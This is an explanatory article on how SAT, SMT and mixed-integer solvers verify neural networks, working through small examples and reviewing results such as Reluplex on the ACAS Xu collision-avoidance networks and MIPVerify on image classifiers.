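# Exact Mathematical Programming Solvers as Tools for AI Safety, and Where They Stop Scaling

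## What exact solvers do and what their answers guarantee

An exact solver is a program that takes a list of constraints and, given enough time, either returns values that satisfy all of them or proves that no such values exist. If there is also a quantity to maximize or minimize, the solver returns a best solution and a proof that no better one exists. The main types are SAT, SMT and mixed-integer programming solvers. Engineers have long used them to check chip designs, draw up schedules and find bugs in software. AI safety researchers have applied them mostly to neural networks, to prove that a network never gives a certain bad output, to find inputs that make it fail, to identify the parts of an input or a network that account for a decision, and to check a model's outputs against written rules.

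A neural network is a function with many numerical weights, which training adjusts to fit data. Each of its layers computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The most common is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Developers usually judge a network by running it on a large collection of inputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) points out that the space of possible inputs is effectively infinite, so no collection covers it. A solver's answer of "no solution" covers every input the constraints describe, which is why the negative answer is the valuable one for safety.

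### SAT: guessing, propagating and learning

SAT is short for satisfiability. A SAT solver works on variables that are either true or false, and on clauses, each of which is a list of alternatives joined by "or". Every clause has to hold. Take three variables p, q and r and three clauses:

- not p, or q
- not p, or r
- not q, or not r

Suppose the solver starts by guessing that p is true. The clause "not p, or q" then forces q to be true, and "not p, or r" forces r to be true. Drawing these forced conclusions is called unit propagation. But now "not q, or not r" fails, which is a conflict. The solver traces the conflict back to the guess about p and adds a new clause, "not p". This clause follows from the original ones, so adding it loses no solutions. With p false, the solver guesses that q is true, propagation makes r false, and every clause holds, so the formula is satisfiable.

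If p is also required to be true, propagation reaches the same conflict before the solver has guessed anything. The solver has no guess to undo, so it returns "unsatisfiable".

On larger formulas, the learned clauses do more than reverse the last guess. *Too much information* (Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz, 2022) works through a ten-variable formula in which the third guess ends in a conflict. The solver traces the conflict to x₃ being false while x₈ is true, and adds the clause "x₃, or not x₈". As long as it keeps that clause, it will not try that combination again anywhere in the search.

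An exact solver is guaranteed to find an answer only if given enough time, which can be very long. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments, and SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula. In practice solvers do far better than this suggests. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) reports the usual explanation, that industrial formulas have a hidden structure the search can exploit, and adds that solvers still perform poorly on certain random and cryptographic formulas. Run times are also erratic. When Krüger and colleagues added random samples of a solver's own learned clauses to a formula, the average run often became much slower, and some runs became extremely long.

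### SMT: the same search with arithmetic

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines a SAT solver with a theory solver, which handles some branch of mathematics such as linear arithmetic. In the same three clauses, q could now stand for the inequality t ≥ 5 and r for t ≥ 3, where t is some number.

The SAT part again finds the solution p false, q true, r false. The theory solver then looks for a number t that is at least 5 and below 3. There is none, so it returns a new clause, "not q, or r", because any number that is at least 5 is also at least 3. Now q can no longer be true, because the new clause would then require r, and the clause "not q, or not r" forbids having both. The SAT part next finds a solution with q false and r true, and the theory solver supplies t = 4.

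If the problem also requires t ≥ 5, it has no solution, even though the bare true/false formula still has one. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, an introductory article on these solvers, describes this back-and-forth and explains that it must end because a formula contains finitely many inequalities, so the theory solver can produce only finitely many new clauses. ReLU networks suit the method well, since each ReLU is a choice between two cases and the rest of the network is linear arithmetic.

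### Mixed-integer programming: bounds and branches

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum under linear constraints, and computers solve even large ones quickly. *Operational Research* (2023) defines mixed-integer programming as the NP-hard generalization in which some or all variables must be integers.

Suppose a team has nine hours and three tests it could run. Test A takes 5 hours and is worth 16 points, test B takes 6 hours and is worth 18, and test C takes 4 hours and is worth 8. The team wants to maximize 16a + 18b + 8c, subject to 5a + 6b + 4c ≤ 9, where a, b and c are each 0 or 1. If the team picks the most valuable test first, it runs only B, worth 18, because neither A nor C fits into the remaining three hours.

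A solver first drops the whole-number requirement, as if the team could run two thirds of a test. The resulting easier problem, called a relaxation, includes every solution of the original, so its best value is never lower than the true best value. Here it is 28, from all of A and two thirds of B. The team can't carry out that plan, but no real plan can be worth more than 28. The solver then splits the problem into cases on the fractional variable, B, and repeats the calculation in each. This procedure is called branch and bound.

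| Case | Best value of the relaxation | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 28 (A and two thirds of B) | Splits on B |
| B left out | 24 (A and C) | Records 24 as the best real plan so far |
| B chosen | 27.6 (B and three fifths of A) | Splits on A |
| B and A chosen | None, since they need 11 hours | Discards the case |
| B chosen, A left out | 24 (B and three quarters of C) | Discards the case, since it cannot beat 24 |

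The answer is A and C, worth 24. A lucky guess could have found the same plan, but the tree also proves, without listing all eight selections, that no other selection does better.

Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, observe that only the decision to discard a case can make a branch-and-bound solver's result wrong, so the solver may choose its splits and the order of its cases by any rule of thumb. They also note that commercial solvers by default stop once the best solution is within 0.01% to 0.0001% of the bound, so "optimal" in practice often means "optimal to within that margin".

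### The verification query

Verifying a network f means proving that a property P holds of f(x) for every input x in a set X. The specification is the formal statement of X and P. The solver receives the negation of this claim as constraints, which require that x lies in X and that P fails for f(x). If the constraints are satisfiable, the network violates the specification, and the solution is a counterexample that anyone can run through the network to confirm the failure. If they are unsatisfiable, P holds for every input in X.

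The most common property in this literature is local robustness. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, X is the set of all inputs x within distance ε of a given input x₀ (‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε), and P requires the correct label to score higher than every other label.

A network small enough to check by hand appears in Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes. It computes the larger of two numbers:

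f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

Let X be all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1. For the property "the output is at most 0.9", a solver can return the counterexample (1, 0), where the output is 1. For "the output is at most 1", there is no counterexample. Testing can easily distinguish these two properties. But "the output is at most 0.9999999" is also false, and a million random pairs would more likely than not contain no violation of it.

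Failures in real networks can be hidden in the same way. The α,β-CROWN team, which develops a leading verifier, used this fact to build SoundnessBench, a benchmark described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Every property in the benchmark is false, and the team planted some of the counterexamples where the usual gradient-guided attacks have difficulty finding them. A verifier that reports any of these properties as proved probably has a bug.

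A ReLU network is linear once we fix which units are active, but it can have too many of these linear pieces to check one at a time. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) constructs a network with a single input and four ReLUs per layer in which every layer multiplies the number of pieces by four. With ten layers, this network has only 40 units but more than a million pieces. A solver therefore has to rule out large groups of pieces at once, as the branch-and-bound tree did with selections of tests. It cannot always do this, because the general problem is NP-hard, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes.

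### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports "verified" for a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always settles the question and never ends on "unknown". Either property is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a plain search for adversarial inputs counts as complete if it reports "verified" whenever it finds none, because it will never find one where none exists. The search is not sound, because it can miss an adversarial input that does exist, and testing has the same limitation.

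Much practical verification work gives up completeness for speed but keeps soundness. The simplest form of bound propagation, for example, passes intervals through a network's layers. In the two-number network, with both inputs between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) lies between 0 and 1. ReLU(x₂) also lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(−x₂) is always 0. Adding these up gives an output range of 0 to 2, while the true range is 0 to 1. The interval calculation is a relaxation because it lets x₂ be 0 in one term and 1 in another at the same time.

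A verifier can prove from these bounds that the output is at most 2. The output is also at most 1, but the verifier cannot prove that from the bounds and has to return "unknown". It must not report a violation, because no actual input produces the value 2. So a relaxation does not prove anything false, though it may fail to prove something true.

Splitting into cases recovers the precision that the intervals lost. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the network's output is x₁, and where x₁ < x₂, it is x₂. Both are at most 1, which proves the property. Szász and colleagues describe the general scheme, in which a verifier divides the problem until fast, sound methods can decide every part. In the worst case, the number of parts doubles with every ReLU whose state the bounds don't determine.

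### Certificates

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such test for an answer of "no solution". Fichte and colleagues recall that in the early SAT competitions, when two solvers disagreed, the judges could test the assignment from the solver that had answered "satisfiable". If the assignment worked, the other solver was wrong, but if it failed, the judges still didn't know whether the other solver's answer of "unsatisfiable" was correct.

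A solver can support its answer with a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a simpler, independent program can check step by step. SAT solvers now produce certificates routinely, although some are enormous. The proof that settled one question about Pythagorean triples takes up about 200 terabytes. Certificates are a newer practice for mixed-integer programs. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) states that it is currently impossible to formally verify a program as complex as SCIP, an academic solver. SCIP can instead write a certificate of each run, which a formally verified program can check.

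*Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) shows how much time and storage certificates can require. It settled one case of a mathematical conjecture by dividing it into 38 subproblems. The run took just under two hours without certificates and a little over four hours with them. The certificates took up 14 gigabytes, and checking them took 1,970 seconds of processor time. Earlier researchers had solved the same case in one sequential run, but they estimated its certificate at over a terabyte, too large for the checker. The 2026 certificates cover only the 38 subproblems, and nobody has yet produced one for the step that divides the problem into them.

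Neural network verifiers face a more basic obstacle. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) write in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, had no formal semantics. It did not define precisely which mathematical problem a query represents, so it is hard to say what a certificate would prove. Version 2.0 adds formal semantics that define this.

### Four questions about any guarantee

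A proof can be correct without establishing what its reader cares about. Readers can check for this by asking what object the proved statement is about, what set it holds over, what specification it uses, and what arithmetic it assumes.

The word "verified" can apply to different objects. In the queries above, the weights are constants and the input varies, so the proof covers one particular set of weights and no longer applies if developers train the network further. Other uses of solvers concern the activations inside a network, or check a single finished output against a rule. A proof about one output does not extend to the model that produced it. The verified network file can also differ from the deployed ones. Roy and colleagues explain that VNN-LIB 1.0 allowed only one network per query, so teams with several networks merged them before verification.

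The set usually covers only a small part of the inputs the network will encounter in use. A proof of local robustness around one photograph covers every alteration of that photograph up to size ε, but no images outside that range. Bollig's version of the property applies to a whole collection of images, such as the training set, but still leaves out images that aren't in the collection.

Someone must also be able to write the specification down. Bollig gives the standard example of an animal classifier, which is correct if it recognizes dogs as dogs. No one can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and a person with such a definition would hardly need the network. People can specify related properties, such as robustness, the equivalence of two networks (which would allow a small one to replace a large one), and a form of fairness that requires the same decision for two loan applicants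 who differ only in sensitive features such as gender. A network could satisfy this fairness property and still discriminate through a postcode that correlates with ethnicity, because the specification does not cover postcodes.

Arithmetic is the least obvious of the four. Solvers often treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network computes in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. On parallel hardware, the order of additions can also change between runs, which can change the result. A proof about the real-valued function may therefore not hold for the deployed program, even if the solver itself makes no rounding errors. VNN-LIB 2.0 requires the author of a query to declare which type of number it uses.

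## Collision-avoidance networks checked with an SMT solver

The best-known case of a verified neural network is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises its own aircraft whether to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. They then replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes.

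Engineers had previously tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) objected in *Reluplex* that such tests cannot rule out a fault at an untested input. They built an SMT solver for ReLU networks, also named Reluplex, and used it to look for proofs that no such faults exist.

### The networks and their properties

Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). A network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs:

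- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

The network returns a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

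Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 states that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". With s for the scores, the formula is:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 ⟹ s(clear) is not the lowest score

Property 8 concerns a single network, the one for a previous advisory of "weak left" and 100 seconds until the loss of vertical separation. With that much time left, the network should either repeat "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is behind on the right and flying in nearly the same direction:

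0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200, 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200 ⟹ s(clear) or s(weak left) is the lowest score

Unlike local robustness, neither formula is tied to a single test point. Property 8 covers every distance up to ten nautical miles and a wide range of speeds, so a proof would hold for all encounters of that kind. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, where solving time can rise quickly with the size of the region. At one test point, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove robustness within a distance of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds within 0.1.

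### How Reluplex searches

An ordinary SMT solver may have to try both cases of every ReLU, which makes 2³⁰⁰ combinations for 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple queries about two of the networks to four SMT solvers and to Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver, with a four-hour limit. Two of the SMT solvers answered none, and the other two answered two each. Gurobi answered three almost at once and timed out whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any query.

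Reluplex delays choosing whether each ReLU is active or inactive. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and at first allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, handles the linear constraints, and the solver corrects the violated ReLUs one at a time.

The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that has one input x, two ReLUs and one output y. The first ReLU receives a = x and returns A, the second receives b = −x and returns B, and y = A + B. The solver must find an x between 0 and 1 that gives a y from 0.5 to 1. All variables start at zero.

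| Step | What is wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | y is below 0.5 | Set y to 0.5 |
| 2 | y is not A + B | Set A to 0.5 |
| 3 | The linear constraints hold, but A is not ReLU(a) | Set a to 0.5 |
| 4 | a is not x | Set x to 0.5 |
| 5 | b is not −x | Set b to −0.5 |

ReLU(b) is now 0, and B is already 0, so every constraint holds and x = 0.5 is a solution. The simplex method made four of the repairs, and only step 3 involved a ReLU. The solver never had to decide in advance which ReLUs were active.

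On larger networks, one repair can undo another, so the search could loop. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and, when the count reaches five, splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive. The ReLU is linear in each case. The solver reports "unsatisfiable" only when every case has ended in a contradiction between linear constraints.

Reluplex also repeatedly tightens the range of each variable, which often shows that a ReLU can only be in one state. Katz and colleagues frequently found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to eliminate the rest. *DeepSafe* (2017), which used Reluplex as its checker, likewise attributes its scalability to the many ReLU constraints it can safely ignore.

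The search is sound in theory, but the program uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

### Why the problem is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a proposed counterexample is quick to check. To prove that it is NP-hard, they showed how to turn any 3-SAT formula, in which each clause has three alternatives, into a network.

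Take the clause "p, or not q, or r", and let the inputs be 1 for true and 0 for false. A small piece of network computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + (1 − q) + r))

The sum p + (1 − q) + r counts how many of the three alternatives are true. If none is true, the ReLU returns 1 and y is 0; otherwise, the ReLU returns 0 and y is 1. The network adds the y values for all n clauses, and some input makes the total n if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

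Network inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the construction has to exclude those values. It can do so by requiring, for a small number ε,

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) = ε

because within that range the left side reaches ε only at x = 0 and x = 1. (The version printed in the paper allows the left side to be anything from 0 to ε, which also lets x = 0.5 through.)

A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT formula. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks, and a trained network may not be one of them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas in much this way. The verifier nnenum settled only 44 of them, although it settled every ACAS Xu query in the same competition. Three other tools settled all 100, so existing verifiers can solve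 at least some networks built from SAT formulas.

Difficulty also depends on how a network represents the function it computes. Relusplitter, another benchmark in the competition, rewrites a network into an equivalent one on which the same property is harder to prove.

### From days to seconds

The original experiments took a long time, and some never finished. Each time below is the total for one property, over all the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

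| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: for a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear" is at most 1500 | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 4.6 days |
| 2: in the same situation, "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3: no "clear" for an intruder approaching head-on | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| 6: "clear" for an intruder far enough away | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
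| 7: no strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| 8: "clear" or "weak left" again | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

For property 8, one of the two that were violated, the solver found an input where the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining. For property 2, the other, they decided that the networks were behaving acceptably, so the mistake was in the specification. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they can rank "clear" last even when the intruder is far away.

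In 2019, Katz and a larger team released Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. It is also based on SMT solving, but it accepts more kinds of layers and activation functions and can search in parallel. Later versions can also write proof certificates. Marabou's developers checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. Those 180 queries, plus one network for each of the other six properties, make up the 186 queries that verifiers now use as a benchmark.

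In the 2025 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per query. Three tools, nnenum, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, settled all 186 queries, proving the property for 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. PyRAT settled all but one, and CORA all but three. Marabou did not take part. On a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, nnenum took less than two seconds each for many of the queries at the start of the published list of running times. Verification is now largely solved for networks of this size and kind.

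### From the network to the flight

Each of these proofs covers a single decision by a network, but a safe flight depends on a sequence of decisions. In Property 3, for example, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time, so if the two are at the same height, the right advice comes too late. The property is a sensible check on the network, but proving it does not show that the system prevents collisions, a question Katz and colleagues left to future work.

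To answer it, a verifier has to model the closed loop, in which the network gives advice, the aircraft moves, and the new position becomes the network's next input. The verifier starts from a set of possible situations and computes a set containing everything the network might advise. From this it computes a set containing every position the aircraft might reach by the next decision, then repeats. Each set is usually somewhat too large, and the next step starts from it, so the excess can grow until the result is useless.

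*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 closed-loop benchmarks. One benchmark, VerticalCAS, is related to ACAS Xu and advises a pilot every second on climbing or descending. It consists of nine networks, each with three inputs and 100 hidden ReLUs. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder's altitude and is descending. The specification requires a vertical gap of more than 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds.

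The advice leaves the pilot some choice in how hard to accelerate. The tools simplified this by assuming that the pilot always chooses the middle option or always the worst one. CORA and CROWN-Reach, which tried both assumptions, got the same results:

| Initial descent | Middle option | Worst option |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Verified | Verified |
| 22.5 feet per second | Verified | Violated |
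| 25.5 feet per second | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 feet per second | Violated | Violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, the same networks pass or fail depending on the assumed pilot behavior. The two assumptions don't cover a pilot who mixes the options, although the specification allows this. The ten seconds also end well before the dangerous loss of horizontal separation, which happens only after 25 seconds.

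Timing assumptions can matter just as much. Three tools verified a pendulum controller, assuming that the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, modeled the same controller as acting continuously and found that it violates its specification.

The networks in these benchmarks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifiers can analyse larger networks in isolation. Verifiers can fail even on small networks when the network runs in a closed loop with the system it controls. CORA and JuliaReach both could not determine whether a spacecraft with a two-layer controller keeps to its speed limit while docking, although simulations suggested that it does. JuliaReach could prove this only for a smaller range of starting speeds.

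### Why this case is unusual

Few networks suit exact verification as well as those of ACAS Xu. Every input is a physical quantity with a unit, so an engineer can express "an intruder ahead and approaching" as five ranges of numbers. The lookup table recorded what the networks were supposed to do, so the counterexample to property 8 was recognizable as a fault.

Having only five inputs also helps the solver. If a verifier divides each input's range into ten parts, it gets 100,000 boxes, which it can examine one by one. Some image classifiers in the 2025 competition have 3,072 inputs, and the same division would produce 10³⁰⁷² boxes. No one can write down which pictures show a pedestrian either, so researchers mostly verify local robustness for image classifiers.

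## Image classifiers written as mixed-integer programs, and the smallest adversarial change

An image classifier has too many inputs for a verifier to split the input space into boxes, but the verifier can split the problem by which ReLUs are active. A mixed-integer solver does this automatically once the network is written as linear constraints with binary variables. The solver can then check local robustness within a given distance ε, or search for the smallest change to an image that changes the classifier's label for it.

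Most of the experiments use two public datasets: MNIST, which contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. Unless stated otherwise, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ distance), so ε = 0.1 allows every pixel to change by up to a tenth of the full range.

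### One ReLU as four inequalities

Let a be the number a ReLU receives and y = ReLU(a) its output. Suppose a lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. The encoding adds a variable z, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ a
- y ≤ u·z
- y ≤ a − l(1 − z)

If z = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires a ≤ 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ a − l, which holds anyway because a is at least l. If z = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal a, the first requires a ≥ 0, and the third holds anyway. So z indicates whether the ReLU is active. Optimization researchers call this a big-M encoding, after the large constant M traditionally used to switch off inequalities that should not apply, and here u and −l take the place of M.

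When the solver drops the whole-number requirement, z can be any number between 0 and 1. To see what the constraints then allow, multiply the third inequality by −l and the fourth by u, both of which are positive, and add the results. The terms with z cancel, which leaves

y ≤ u(a − l) / (u − l)

This inequality, together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ a, describes a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The graph of the ReLU function is the two lower sides, but the relaxation allows any point in the triangle. The error is largest at a = 0, where y should be 0 but can be as high as −lu/(u − l).

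Constants that are larger than necessary still give a correct encoding, but they make the triangle bigger. For a ReLU whose input lies between −0.1 and 2, the largest error is about 0.095. If a programmer uses −2 and 2 to keep the formula symmetric, the largest error rises to 1.

If the bounds show that a is never negative, then y = a. If they show that a is never positive, then y = 0. In both cases the ReLU needs no binary variable. Researchers call these ReLUs stable and the rest unstable, and the solver only ever has to branch on the unstable ones.

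### A network with two ReLUs

Take the network

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

with both inputs between −1 and 1. Each sum lies between −2 and 2, so interval bounds give at most 2 for each ReLU and at most 4 for y.

With l = −2 and u = 2, the triangle limits each ReLU to (a + 2)/2. Adding the two limits gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This bound is better because x₂ cancels, while the interval calculation does not account for the inputs that the two sums share. One solution of the relaxation is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Each ReLU then has an input of 1, but the relaxation sets z to 0.75, which allows an output of 1.5. The real network outputs 2 at that point.

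Suppose the property to prove is that y is at most 2.5. The relaxation's bound of 3 is too loose to prove this, so the solver branches on the signs of the two sums.

| Case | Bound on y | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 3 | Splits on x₁ + x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 (the first ReLU is 0, the second at most 2) | Closes the case |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 3 | Splits on x₁ − x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2 (y = 2x₁) | Closes the case |
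| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 (y = x₁ + x₂) | Closes the case |

In the third row, the first ReLU equals x₁ + x₂ exactly, but the second is still replaced by its triangle relaxation. The bound is 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1). After the second split, the tree has three leaves, each with a bound of 2, and the property holds. The true maximum is 2, because the input (1, 0) attains this bound.

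If the query covers only inputs within 0.3 of the point (0.7, 0), both sums lie between 0.1 and 1.3. Both ReLUs are then stable, y equals 2x₁, and a single linear program gives the exact answer. Local robustness queries on image classifiers are easier to solve for the same reason, because a small region around one image leaves most ReLUs with only one possible state.

### MIPVerify

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) used this encoding in a verifier called MIPVerify, which passes the problem to Gurobi. This commercial solver had timed out in the Reluplex experiments whenever it needed to split into cases. Much of the improvement came from preprocessing before Gurobi's main search.

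MIPVerify first bounds the input to every ReLU with interval arithmetic, which is fast but gives loose bounds in deeper layers. If these bounds don't determine the sign of a ReLU's input, it computes tighter ones by solving linear programs over the relaxed earlier layers. It stops as soon as the ReLU is known to be stable, since tighter bounds would not change the encoding. MIPVerify also leaves out any label whose highest possible score is below another label's lowest possible score, since that label can never have the top score.

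Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of these choices on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. The full method took an average of 3.5 seconds per image at ε = 0.1. Without the initial interval step, it took 7.8 seconds. When they computed the bounds for all possible images instead of only those within ε, it took 58 seconds. With symmetric constants in the encoding, it took 4,598 seconds, about 1,300 times as long as the full method.

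"Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming" reports that MIPVerify was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding smallest adversarial changes. The networks compared were small, with two or three layers of 20 units, and the Reluplex times came from another group's paper.

The main experiment covered whole test sets, with solving time limited to 1,200 seconds per image. All the networks were trained with methods meant to make them robust. In the table's convolutional networks, each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, and the residual network also has shortcuts that skip layers. "Wrong label" includes images that the network misclassifies without any change.

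| Network | ReLUs | Unstable (mean) | ε | Wrong label | Proved robust | Unsettled | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 400 | 55 | 0.1 | 9.74% | 90.26% | 0 | 4 s |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 500 | 298 | 0.1 | 14.36% | 69.19% | 16.45% | 312 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 4,804 | 121 | 0.1 | 4.38% | 95.62% | 0 | 4 s |
| The same design, trained differently | 4,804 | 546 | 0.1 | 4.21% | 92.79% | 3.00% | 136 s |
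| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 312 | 0.1 | 2.73% | 97.26% | 0.01% | 46 s |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 6,244 | 371 | 2/255 | 49.84% | 49.80% | 0.36% | 22 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | 1,906 | 8/255 | 77.29% | 22.40% | 0.31% | 15 s |

The number of ReLUs is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The network with 500 was the hardest because more than half of its ReLUs were unstable and MIPVerify could not rule out any labels. The large convolutional network has almost a hundred times as many ReLUs but about the same number of unstable ones. For the small convolutional network in the third row, Gurobi settled over 95% of the images without branching.

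The paper's claim to have verified a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs refers to the residual network, which mislabels 73% of unaltered test photographs. Training that fixes the signs of many ReLUs makes verification easier but can reduce accuracy.

For networks with no unsettled images, the table gives the exact share of test images that an attacker could get misclassified. Earlier evaluations relied on attacks such as projected gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the image in the direction that most increases the network's error while staying within ε. Under this attack, a version of the small convolutional network trained for ε = 0.4 misclassified 39.22% of the test images. The exact figure was 48.98%, so the attack missed adversarial examples for nearly a tenth of the test set. It was most likely to fail when the nearest adversarial example was almost ε away.

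The results also depend on the solver. Gurobi settled every image for the 4,804-ReLU network, but the open-source solver GLPK left 3.8% undecided. When time is limited, an exact search can also fail on images that a good relaxation can verify. For the 500-ReLU network, MIPVerify ran out of time on 372 images that an earlier verifier proved robust. That verifier used the same kind of relaxation that had guided the network's training.

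### Later encodings

Researchers have since tried to tighten the relaxation or reduce the number of binary variables. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) studies networks whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose hidden neurons output only 0 or 1. Such networks save memory and power on small devices, but their big-M relaxation is very loose because each neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold.

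Earlier integer-programming methods solved a separate program for each wrong label. Kim and Luedtke put the choice of label into a single program. They also added inequalities that every integer solution satisfies but many fractional ones violate. They find these inequalities one layer at a time. If a neuron always outputs the same value in the region, they fix its output at that value. They then check pairs of neurons. If two neurons can never both output 1, for instance, they add x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 for their outputs. Each check involves only one layer and no big-M constraints, so it is much easier than the full problem.

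The experiments used nine MNIST networks with 200 to 1,100 hidden neurons, ten images per network and a one-hour limit for each verification attempt. Distance was the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels (the ℓ1 distance). On the largest network, the average verified distance was 0.64 with separate programs, 2.17 with the single program and 3.88 with the added inequalities. Even 3.88 is a smaller change than turning four of the 784 pixels from black to white. On the smallest network, all the methods averaged 7.23.

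*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) reduces the number of binary variables in ordinary ReLU networks. The two-ReLU network above illustrates the idea. To minimize y, a solver needs only the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ a for each ReLU, because minimizing already pushes each output down to its correct value. It needs binary variables only when it pushes an output up, as it does when maximizing y. A negative weight on a ReLU reverses the two cases.

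To tighten bounds, a verifier must minimize and maximize each neuron's input. Each unstable ReLU in the layer before that neuron needs its binary variable in only one of these two problems, which halves the total number of binary variables for that layer. Xu and colleagues prove that the same saving is impossible in earlier layers unless P = NP. Their verifier, LayerABS, therefore works forward through the network and treats each layer in turn as if it were the last.

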